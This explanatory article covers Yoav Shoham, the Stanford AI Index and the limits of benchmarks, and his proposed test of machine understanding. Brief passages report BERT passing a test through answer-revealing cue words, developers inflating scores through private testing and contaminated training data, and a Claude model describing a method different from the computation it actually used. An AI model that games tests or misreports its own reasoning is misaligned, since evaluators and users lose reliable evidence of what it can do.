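# Yoav Shoham on the limits of metrics and benchmarks for tracking AI progress

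## Yoav Shoham and the purpose of the AI Index

Yoav Shoham is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of the company AI21 Labs. He conceived the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report on artificial intelligence that tracks how many papers researchers publish, how much money investors put into startups, how well the best systems do on standard tests and, in later editions, what governments and the public think of the technology. The first edition came out in November 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. Shoham and his co-authors held from the start that the index's measures could not capture common sense or general ability, and in 2024 he proposed a formal test of whether a machine understands a subject.

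### Shoham's career and interests

Shoham was born in Haifa and studied computer science at the Technion. In *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, a spring 2026 interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, he says he did so reluctantly and under pressure from his parents. He stayed in the field because artificial intelligence let him work on how intelligent a machine could be, which he considered a philosophical question. He went to Yale for his doctorate in 1982 and then spent 30 years at Stanford. His research covers AI, game theory and multi-agent systems (the study of how several decision-makers, human or software, interact). According to AI21's *Our Mission*, he was once a principal scientist at Google. He has sold three startups. In June 2023 he became head of the scientific advisory committee for Israel's national AI program.

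AI21 is the part of Shoham's career that matters most for judging what he says about measurement. Shoham, who is its chairman, founded the company with Amnon Shashua and Ori Goshen in 2017, the same year as the first AI Index. Its first product was a writing assistant called Wordtune. When that market became crowded, the company turned to language models for businesses. Shoham told Calcalist that these customers will not trust a system that is right only 95% of the time. AI21's main product is now Maestro, which manages AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Maestro predicts the cost and chance of success of different combinations of models and tools, then runs simulations to find the best one. In May 2026 the company stopped selling its language models as separate products, put all its resources into this technology and cut its staff from about 180 people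 to around 70, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua has since told the company he intends to leave, and put its valuation in its 2023 funding round at $1.4 billion.

So Shoham has a commercial interest in arguing that language models are unreliable on their own, because his company sells a way to make them more reliable. That does not discredit the argument, but it is a reason to want support from people who do not sell the remedy. AI21 also sold language models for years, so it stood to gain from enthusiasm about them. And Shoham's doubts predate Maestro. In November 2017, when AI21 was less than a year old, he told Stanford's news office that computers lacked a small child's common sense.

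### How the Index began

The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Eric Horvitz, a Stanford alumnus and former president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Mary Horvitz set up and endowed AI100 in 2014. AI100 conducts periodic reviews, and its first report, in autumn 2016, was an attempt to anticipate how AI would affect city life by 2030.

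Such a review depends on its writers' judgement, and years can pass before the next one. Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, explained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) that the project wanted more continuous metrics to go with its reviews and had provided seed money for the Index. Shoham supplied the idea and assembled the steering committee. He wanted a measuring stick based on facts because, as he said in the same announcement, people discussing AI were "flying blind", without the data to evaluate what was going on in the field.

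A month later, in *Towards the AI Index*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Shoham (2017) explained more carefully what the facts were for. He began with the questions people were asking about AI. Some were about the technology itself, such as which areas were progressing and how fast. Others were about whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, or eliminate jobs, deepen biases and concentrate wealth and knowledge in few hands. Opinions diverged, which Shoham thought natural in a fast-moving field with more unknowns than knowns. Because of this uncertainty, he wanted the debate "anchored in fact". He wrote that keeping up was hard for people who worked in AI and harder for outsiders, and that researchers had a responsibility to communicate clearly about their field. The Index would supply a factual basis for the debate, openly and not for profit.

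This is a fairly modest aim. Shoham did not promise that the Index would answer the questions on his list, and a yearly collection of data could not settle most of them. Nobody can work out from a count of new startups whether AI will lengthen lives. The Index can rule out some claims, such as that investors have lost interest, and give people who disagree about the future the same figures to argue from. This distinction makes later criticism of the Index easier to assess, because a measure can fail to show how intelligent machines are and still do the job Shoham gave it.

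### Who wrote it and who paid

According to MIT Technology Review, five people wrote the first report: Shoham; the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson; Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International; Jack Clark, then director of policy at OpenAI; and the project manager, Calvin LeGassick. Funding came from AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao. Much of the data came from outside suppliers, which Stanford News said included the scientific publisher Elsevier, the job sites Indeed and Monster, the startup database Crunchbase and two teams at Google.

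Companies with a stake in AI therefore helped fund the Index and supply its data, and one of its authors worked for a leading AI developer. None of this shows that a sponsor shaped a finding, but it does mean that outsiders need to be able to check the Index. To make that possible, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues released the raw data behind the charts in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (2019), with an appendix on sources and methods. Organizations with a stake in AI's success still produce much of the field's data, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which now houses the Index, acknowledged in the introduction to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

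Shoham led the Index at first but no longer does. He gave up the chair of its steering committee between December 2019 and March 2021. The third edition, published in December 2019, lists him as chair and Perrault as report coordinator. No edition is dated 2020. The fourth, the AI Index (2021), published in March of that year, lists Clark and Perrault as co-directors and Shoham as an ordinary member with the title "Founding Director". His listed affiliation was Stanford alone in 2019, although AI21 was already two years old, and has been Stanford and AI21 Labs since 2021.

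In the 2026 edition, Perrault co-chairs the committee with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, and Shoham is one of 16 other members. Brynjolfsson and Clark, who is now at Anthropic, also remain, so everyone who wrote the first report except LeGassick is on the committee. Shoham is also listed as a contributor to the chapters on research and development and on technical performance. The acknowledgement covers data, analysis, advice and commentary together, and the technical performance chapter alone has 15 contributors, so no particular sentence in a recent edition can be assumed to express Shoham's opinion. His own views are in his interviews and signed papers.

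### What the 2017 report contained

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first in the series, divides its main data into the "how much" and the "how good" of AI. Nearly everything in later editions fits one of these two categories.

The "how much" part, called Volume of Activity, included counts of papers, students, startups, job openings and conference attendees. There were 14 times as many active AI startups as in 2000, and venture capital investment had risen sixfold over the same period. Researchers were publishing nine times as many AI papers a year as two decades earlier. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory course on machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) had grown 45-fold in 30 years.

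The "how good" part, Technical Performance, contained test results, such as how accurately systems recognized objects in images and how well they proved mathematical theorems. The results showed image and speech recognition close to human level, if not past it.

Shorter sections followed. One, on derivative measures, compared the trends with each other and combined some of them into an experimental AI Vibrancy Index, meant to express how lively the field was across universities and industry. Another listed areas in which machines had approached or overtaken people, including chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. A chapter called "What's Missing?" set out the report's own gaps, and an expert forum printed comments from other specialists. Shoham named more gaps at the launch, telling Stanford News that the report was still very centred on the United States, needed a greater diversity of voices and ought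 to count government and corporate investment as well as venture capital. The AI Index (2018) concedes in its introduction that the 2017 edition was heavily skewed towards North America, and makes global context one of its two objectives, alongside refreshing the old metrics.

The AI Index is a collection of separate measures, not a single number that rises or falls like a stock market index. The name can mislead, especially since the Stanford announcement mentioned both the S&P 500 and gross domestic product. The Index started with at least 18 measures, plus the technical results, and has grown a great deal since. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the one before. The Index is closer to a statistical yearbook, in which some measures may rise while others fall, and readers have to decide which ones are relevant to their question.

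### Benchmarks, activity counts, composite indexes and saturation

Four terms are needed to discuss what these data can show.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a system tries to fix real problems reported in open-source software, and tests check whether each fix works. The score is the share of problems solved. The main appeal of benchmarks is that scores can be compared directly, because every system faces the same problems under the same rule. Strictly, though, a score only measures how well a system does on those problems.

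An activity count measures how much is going on in AI, not how good the systems are. Perrault and colleagues reported that NeurIPS, then the largest AI conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, 41% more than the year before. That is good evidence of interest in the field, but attendance can change regardless of whether systems improve. A pandemic, for example, could reduce attendance in a year when systems improve greatly.

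A composite index combines several measures into a single number, as the AI Vibrancy Index did. The problem is that countries' rankings can depend on how the index's builders choose to weight the measures, even when the data stay the same. Suppose country A scores 90 out of 100 for research papers and 40 for investment, while country B scores 50 and 70. If both measures count equally, A leads by 65 to 60. If investment counts double, B leads by about 63 to 57. The committee was aware of this problem, and when it released a tool for comparing countries in 2019, it let users set the weights themselves instead of publishing one ranking.

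A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If three systems score 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, the differences may be due to luck or a few faulty questions, and a much better system could gain only two points. Researchers then write a harder test. When GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, became too easy for the best systems, researchers followed it with SuperGLUE. By early 2021, the AI Index was reporting that systems had reached human level on SuperGLUE too.

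Reaching human level on a benchmark is easy to confuse with saturating it. According to the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year. The human baseline is the score people reach, which may be well below the maximum. If people score 70 out of 100, a system that matches them could still gain 30 points, and researchers can keep using the benchmark to distinguish better systems from worse ones for some time.

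## Benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning and general ability

The first AI Index, Stanford HAI's 2017 report, contained some impressive test results. In the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, the best systems' error rate fell from 28.5% in 2010 to below 2.5% by 2017, while people get about 5% wrong. Most of the report's human-level milestones were in games, including Othello, checkers and poker, but they also included speech recognition on recorded phone calls and skin cancer classification, where a system trained on 129,450 clinical images did about as well as 21 dermatologists.

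Shoham and his co-authors warned readers not to infer from these results that a system could carry a skill over to tasks that differ from those on which it was trained or tested. Researchers often frame tasks narrowly to make progress on a specific problem, and a system's performance may drop sharply if the task changes even slightly. They gave the example of a person who can read Chinese characters, who probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and could recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant. In 2017 each of these abilities would have required a very different AI system.

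The example shows why the same score can mean different things for a person and a machine. A reading test is a fair guide to a person's general ability in Chinese because people who learn to read a language usually learn much else about it too. A program that has only learned to match pictures of characters to their meanings could get the same score and be unable to do anything else.

The 2018 AI Index added four milestones to the list, and the committee repeated its warning there, writing that such achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize". In one of the new milestones, a Microsoft system matched human quality in translating a standard set of Chinese news stories into English. "Nothing" is about right for a single result like this, but it would be too strong for a long list of results from one system, because a program that could play Go, grade tumours and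 translate the news would clearly have some breadth. But the milestones of 2017 and 2018 came from many separate programs.

### Why the first report may have been too optimistic

The 2017 AI Index report also warns that it may give too optimistic a picture of the field. Researchers tend to track progress in the areas where progress has been good, and the Index collects the results they track, so its charts overrepresent those areas. This problem would remain even if every score in the report were correct. Suppose AI systems are improving quickly at four of ten important abilities. If only those four have benchmarks, every chart goes up, and a reader can't see that the field is stuck on the other six.

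The authors left out dialogue and planning because neither had a standard benchmark, and common sense because it had seen too little progress to measure. They left out some other areas because they had not yet collected the data. Only the omission of common sense clearly made the report too optimistic, since systems were doing badly at it. The uncollected data could have made the report either more or less optimistic.

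Three of the outside experts whose comments the authors printed had doubts that more data of the same kind would not remove. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, wrote that nobody knows how to measure progress towards general AI. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia pointed out that easily obtained data may not be the most informative. Barbara Grosz of Harvard wanted the Index to measure the effects of AI on people. Wooldridge's objection is the most serious for anyone hoping to use the Index to predict when machines will match people, because it implies that no existing chart measures progress towards that point.

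### The five-year-old and the newspapers

When the report was launched in 2017, Shoham told Stanford News that AI had made "truly amazing strides" in a decade, but that computers still lacked "the common sense or the general intelligence of even a 5-year-old". The comparison was an expert's judgement rather than a test result, and the report had no measurements of common sense or general intelligence. It was a reasonable judgement at the time, when different programs handled speech, pictures and games.

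Journalists took quite different messages from the report. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) focused mainly on the warnings. Brynjolfsson told the magazine that "we are a long way from artificial general intelligence". The article also quoted Wooldridge's comment that AI was in a bubble but left out his point that there was substance beneath it. The Irish Times concentrated on the growth in startups, investment and jobs. Tech Monitor, apparently using the Index's figures, presented the scores as a contest between machines and employees, and described speech recognition as "neck-and-neck with human ability".

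The columnist Leonid Bershidsky went furthest, arguing in Bloomberg View's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* that current methods did not qualify as intelligent at all. He compared them to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese fools Chinese speakers outside the room by following written instructions for matching symbols. Bershidsky also wrote that the Index "estimates" machines' common sense at far below a five-year-old's, which makes a judgement sound like a measurement. He concluded that machines could not take control from people without entirely new approaches. The report does not support that conclusion, because if benchmark scores cannot show that a method leads to general ability, they cannot rule it out either.

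### GLUE and saturation

In May 2018, within six months of the first report, researchers released GLUE, a benchmark of nine English-language tasks that addressed part of the report's criticism. Its creators wanted to encourage systems that were not tailored to any one task. One of the tasks drew on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. (In "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" is the cup.) By the autumn, according to the 2018 AI Index, the best systems had closed about half the gap between the first published result and the estimated human level of about 90%. Francesca Rossi of IBM wrote in the same edition that the Index still needed measures of common sense and dialogue.

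ImageNet, by contrast, had become too easy for AI systems. The contest ended in 2017, and the committee switched to results from research papers, which used a public set of images instead of the contest's hidden ones. Researchers can adjust a system until it does well on images they can see, so the later scores are slightly weaker evidence than the contest's.

By 2023 this was happening across the field. Vanessa Parli, a member of the steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that the team had analysed more than 50 benchmarks, seen minimal progress on most of them and dropped some from the report. The best ImageNet accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. These figures count only a system's first guess, so they don't show a decline from the 2017 contest result, which allowed five guesses per picture. On a test of questions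 about images, the best system scored 84.3%, against about 80% for people. Parli noted that ChatGPT did quite well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers and was hard to work with.

Saturation can therefore mislead in two ways. A score near the maximum can make a system look finished when it still fails in ordinary use. A flat line can also make it look as if progress has stalled when systems are improving at things the test does not cover. The 2017 authors had not considered this second error, which understates the pace of progress.

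### Harder tests of reasoning

Researchers responded with harder questions. GPQA, from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult to answer by searching the web. Experts score about 81% on the hardest subset. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the best score on that subset rose from 38.8% in 2023 to 87.7% in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 became the first model to beat the experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best score a year later as 93%.

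GPQA is still an exam in subjects that language models have read extensively about. ARC-AGI, which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019, is closer to what the 2017 authors found missing. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system cannot prepare by memorizing answers. It must infer the rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, only ideas that children master early, such as objects and simple arithmetic. This makes ARC-AGI one of the better checks in the Index on Shoham's remark about five-year-olds.

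For years, results on ARC-AGI supported Chollet. The best system scored 20% in 2020 and only 33% four years later, while other systems were surpassing people on many language tests. This strongly supports the argument that the early Index was too optimistic, because a chart of ARC-AGI scores would have shown much slower progress than the charts it printed. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when OpenAI spent more on computing than the rules allowed. Chollet's team released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it.

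So Shoham's remark is out of date for this kind of puzzle. The committee cautions that ARC-AGI tests one form of abstraction, not general intelligence, and a five-year-old has other abilities. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks in the results Stanford HAI collected for 2026. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Models' wrong answers were typically off by one to three hours, and people's by three minutes. Yet a Google model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Almost any person who can do that can also tell the time, which is the point of the Chinese example.

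Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,700 expert-level questions. Its creators tried every candidate question on the leading models and threw out any that a model could answer, so the best score at launch, 8.8%, would have been low almost regardless of the models' ability. This selection bias is the reverse of the bias in the 2017 report. The later rise to 38.3% is more informative than the starting score, though it fell short of the 50% that the creators thought possible by the end of 2025.

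### Planning, and changing the wording

The 2017 authors left out planning, among other areas, because it had no standard benchmark. PlanBench, which a group at Arizona State University released in 2022, provided one. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, a model must plan how to build stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems with the wording disguised. The correct plans have the same structure, so a system that understands the problem should do about equally well on both.

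A direct test in 2024 supported the claim that performance may collapse when somebody changes a task slightly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of ordinary planning problems but 0.8% of the disguised versions, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, fell from 97.8% to 52.8%. It also solved only 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 moves. Its score on the ordinary problems alone would have given a very misleading idea of how well it could plan.

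Corrêa and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025, with 45 tasks in each of eight kinds of planning problem. Added together, the results that Stanford HAI reproduces show that GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 tasks in their normal wording and 152 in scrambled wording. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, solved 204 both times. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 157 to 93, but Google's Gemini only fell from 155 to 146. The 2017 claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Scrambling the wording still lowered these models' scores, but no longer to almost zero, and it made little difference to Gemini's.

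### Faulty questions and flattering scores

All of this assumes that the scores are sound. Truong and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions by analysing patterns in models' answers. For example, a question that strong models miss and weak models get right may have a mistake in its answer key. Experts then reviewed the flagged questions. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the findings, error rates ranged from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks and were highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

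That summary probably overstates the problem. The chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. On that reading, the 42% refers to the 21 faulty questions reviewers found among those 50, not to GSM8K as a whole, which has more than a thousand test questions. Even a few dozen faulty questions matter when the leading models are a point or two apart, but they could not explain a rise from 40% to 90%.

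Singh and colleagues (2025) examined a different weakness, in the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The Arena partly supplies the measure of dialogue that the Index lacked in 2017. But a company that can test several versions of a model in private and publish only the highest-rated gains an advantage unrelated to quality. If it tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each one's rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top models of the four leading companies. The order of the companies at the top is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, although the Arena can still distinguish a good model from a poor one.

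Companies can also make their models look better by using prompting methods that their rivals do not, and a model's training data may have included the test questions. Outside testers have sometimes got lower scores than the developers reported. The committee describes these problems openly but says it assumes that the results companies report are accurate. This is a weakness in a project that set out to give the debate a factual basis. The committee could at least mark which scores outside testers have reproduced.

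### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, rather than on exam questions. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In the same year, the best models outscored experts on GPQA by about 12 percentage points, so GPQA scores were a poor guide to how much paid work AI could take over.

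A low score at launch does not indicate a lasting limit. The best scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both more than doubled within a year or so. A low starting score also leaves a test plenty of room to distinguish better models from worse ones. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had little room left by early 2026, when the top 15 models scored within about four points of each other.

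The Remote Labor Index is itself a benchmark and may saturate like the others, but interpreting its scores requires less inference. If an agent completes half of a sample of freelance projects to a professional standard, that is direct evidence about freelance projects, with no need to guess how answering chemistry questions relates to doing a job.

### Which objections remain

Of the 2017 claims, the one that most clearly no longer holds is that each skill needs its own system. By 2025, Stanford HAI was reporting that one model could handle all language tasks and that some could handle images too, which its committee called "a very important AI advance". The Chinese example no longer works as written, since a single model can now read the characters, discuss the culture and suggest what to order. But the clocks and the disguised blocks show that it is still unsafe to assume a model has a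 skill because a person with similar scores would have it.

Mackworth's point about easy data still applies. Most benchmarks consist of questions with one correct answer because a computer can mark them easily. The 2025 committee acknowledged that it is much harder to write benchmarks for work that people and machines do together, where people behave unpredictably and many answers may be right. The Remote Labor Index does not use single-answer questions, and it needs a person to compare each piece of work with a professional's.

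Grosz's request is also largely unmet on the technical side of the Index. Most widely used benchmarks still test a system alone, although in practice people often supervise it and correct its work. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and researchers score the pair. Such a test could show whether a model makes its users better at their work, which cannot be learned from testing the model alone.

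There is still no agreed definition of general AI, so nobody can tell from a benchmark score how close a system is to it. Researchers can measure narrower abilities well, and they can check whether a skill holds up when the wording changes or the puzzle is of a new kind. In 2024 Shoham proposed a formal test of understanding that takes this narrower approach, assessing whether a system understands one subject at a time.

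## Shoham's proposed test of understanding

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) observe that people understand particular subjects, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism, so a test of understanding has to name its subject. Kevin Leyton-Brown is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and both men listed AI21 as an affiliation. Their test treats people and machines alike and is based only on how well they answer questions. This makes it similar to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's.

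### The two conditions

To define a subject, an examiner needs a scope, which consists of a set of questions and a probability distribution that determines how often each one comes up. The examiner also needs a set of possible answers, which always includes "I don't know", and a scoring rule that gives each answer a mark from 0 to 1. The word "arithmetic" is not enough to fix a scope, because people expect more of a Fields medallist than of a tenth-grader. A scope can be a list of questions or a recipe for generating them, such as drawing two numbers between 0 and a million and one of the four basic operations. It should include natural rewordings of its questions, so that an agent can't pass by learning particular phrasings.

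A score of 0 means the answer is ridiculous. "I don't know" may be a ridiculous answer to what 1 + 1 makes, but it deserves a high mark as an answer to whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

An agent understands the subject if its average score over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is no higher than a tiny limit. It can be wrong fairly often, as long as its wrong answers are almost never ridiculous. The limit is above zero because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses, and because no finite number of questions can distinguish an agent that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that almost never does.

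The average score cannot replace the limit on ridiculous answers. Suppose one agent answers 95% of questions perfectly and the other 5% ridiculously, while a duller agent scores 0.75 on every question. The erratic agent has the higher average, 0.95, but only the duller one passes. A high average does limit ridiculous answers somewhat, since an agent that averages 0.95 can't give them more than 5% of the time. But the test allows about 1 in 2,000, and an average guarantees that only if it is above 0.9994. Most benchmarks report just an average, so this limit is the main thing the test adds.

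### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the examiner draws questions at random and accepts 95% confidence in the result. The passing grade of 0.7 is the easy part to check. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the examiner can conclude that its true average is at least 0.81. By the same formula, 26 questions would have been enough to show that it passes.

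Ridiculous answers are much harder to rule out because the limit is so low. The authors set it by requiring that an agent have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. If the probability of a ridiculous answer is r, the chance of 100 clean answers is (1 − r)^100, and setting this equal to 0.95 gives r = 0.00051. (The paper prints 0.00052, a small slip.)

An agent that answers n questions without a ridiculous answer may just have been lucky. If its rate of ridiculous answers is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the probability would be below 5%, so the examiner can treat this value of r as the highest plausible rate. For 1,000 questions it is 0.0030, almost six times the limit. The agent would have to answer about 5,800 questions without a ridiculous answer to bring it down to the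 limit.

The next table gives the highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers for an agent that has given none and for one that has given three. An agent passes if this rate is below the 0.051% limit.

| Questions asked | No ridiculous answers | Three ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

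Failing a bad agent takes fewer questions. An agent that gives ridiculous answers 1% of the time is about twenty times over the limit, but one ridiculous answer in 100 doesn't prove that it is over, because an agent right at the limit would give at least one in about one test out of twenty. Ten ridiculous answers in 1,000 are too many to be chance, so the agent fails. If the result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, the examiner has to ask more questions.

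As a rule of thumb, the authors suggest 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. Even these numbers depend on a careful choice of formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound, would require millions of questions because it ignores how little the frequency of a very rare event varies from sample to sample. An exam of 10,000 questions is too long for any school to set, but a machine can take it. People usually have to mark the answers, however, and at $10 each that costs $100,000. The examiner would have to pay again whenever the developer retrained the model or the questions changed.

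### What explanations add

Teachers can test understanding with less effort by asking pupils to explain their answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham adapt this method by requiring the explanation to be an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a lookup table. If the agent gives a correct procedure, the examiner can credit the agent with every question the procedure covers.

Their example is a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. The agent gives its procedure for multiplication and gets a third of the literature questions right. The examiner then asks only about literature. Since half the scope is no longer in doubt, the margin of error halves. Halving it by asking more questions instead would take four times as many questions for the average score and about twice as many for ridiculous answers. The number of clean answers needed to pass falls from 5,800 to about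 2,900. If procedures covered 99% of a scope, 57 would be enough.

These savings depend on two assumptions: that the agent really used the procedure it gives, and that it would apply it reliably to all the other questions the procedure covers. The authors admit that the second is more optimistic. The standard is demanding. If the agent departs from its multiplication procedure once in 1,000 questions and gives a ridiculous answer each time, those lapses alone account for nearly all the ridiculous answers allowed across the scope.

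Later research counts against both assumptions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they can explain. Seven models defined 32 concepts, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. But on concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

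A definition is less precise than the procedures Leyton-Brown and Shoham have in mind, and newer models may do better. *PotARCin* (2026) comes closer to testing such a procedure, because it asked five models to write the rule behind an abstract puzzle as a program. Even when the program was correct, the models' answers to other questions about the same puzzle frequently contradicted the program. The reasoning models in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) also often failed to apply a rule consistently to different test cases of one puzzle.

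Mancoridis and colleagues also offer a reason why explanations work better for testing people than for testing models. People misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Models make stranger mistakes, and a short exam written for people may miss them. The full random test avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on assumptions about what kind of mistakes an agent makes, but giving credit for explanations brings the problem back.

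### Can answers alone show understanding?

The test rests on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which a concept means no more than its practical effects. The authors hold that an agent understands if it behaves in every respect as though it does, and that looking inside it would add nothing.

Christopher Potts and colleagues had argued against this approach in 2021, partly because systems can game behavioural tests. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) give an example in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. The language model BERT scored nearly as well as humans on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Words such as "not" helped to give away the right answer, and when researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

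Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree that existing tests are the wrong ones and reply that theirs has better criteria, which only partly answers the objection. Random questions from a wide scope are harder to rehearse than a published list, and rewording them would expose some tricks. But random sampling only protects against a system passing by luck. If questions across the whole scope contain the same clue to the answer, a system that exploits it will pass however many the examiner draws.

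The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a deeper objection, that a model trained only to predict words learns the form of language and not its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle", which a model can use without ever having felt a tickle. Leyton-Brown and Shoham answer that "meaning" is too vague a term to settle the question. They ask whether linking words to any database of facts would count as giving them meaning, and they say the claim that understanding needs something more is merely asserted. In a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in natural language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense.

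The reply is fair as a demand for clearer terms, but it does not refute Bender and Koller. A definition that leaves feelings out won't persuade someone who thinks understanding a tickle includes knowing how it feels. The definition's advantage is practical, since people who disagree about meaning can still agree on whether a system passed.

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements in a table and is right 83% of the time. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. If understanding consists of performance, the table understands falling objects better. If performance is only evidence of understanding, the formula may understand them better, because it captures how time and distance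 are related. Under Shoham's definition, both could pass with a grade of 0.7, provided their errors were not ridiculous. But if the scope includes many fall times that are missing from the table, the table fails. A well-chosen scope can therefore reveal much of what other philosophers expect to learn by inspecting the program.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. People rely on compact models of cause and effect, while language models may get similar results from an enormous number of statistical associations. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply that one framework can cover different kinds if the examiner varies the questions, answers and explanations. That works only when different kinds of understanding lead to different answers, and one possibility Mitchell and Krakauer raise is that two systems reach the same answers by different means.

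### Who decides what is ridiculous?

The framework takes the scoring rule as given, so whoever writes or applies the rule decides how answers are scored. Under the framework, examiners need not list ridiculous answers in advance and can add to them later, because a complete list would be impossible to write and developers could train their models to avoid the items on it. This is sensible, but it lets an examiner who dislikes a result reclassify a wrong answer as ridiculous.

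Very small disagreements about marking can change the result. An agent passes if it gives no ridiculous answers in 10,000. If it gives one, its highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers is 0.057%, slightly over the 0.05% limit, so the examiner can't pass it. If markers wrongly call one good answer in 1,000 ridiculous, a perfect agent will appear to give ridiculous answers at twice the limit. Well-known benchmarks have a higher error rate than that. Using several independent markers would help, but it would multiply the cost of marking.

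The test also treats all ridiculous answers as equally bad, but when Shoham talks about using AI, he judges mistakes by their consequences. He told Calcalist that chatbots gave him logical-sounding arguments about a stone he was sculpting, and that these could be wrong. He said a mistake there hardly mattered, but one that led to an operation would. An examiner can account for this by setting a lower limit on ridiculous answers for medicine than for sculpture, but a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many questions.

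People who write questions may also leave out whatever seems too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge this risk, and the first AI Index had a similar gap because it lacked measures of common sense. They suspect that an agent without such background knowledge would eventually fail on harder questions. This argument is less convincing now that models can solve Olympiad mathematics problems but still misread clocks.

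### The verdict on language models

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in June 2024 that language models could pass their test in very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but did not understand any nontrivial subject. They had not run the test. Their only example is a conversation with ChatGPT on 19 November 2023, which they say was not a rare case.

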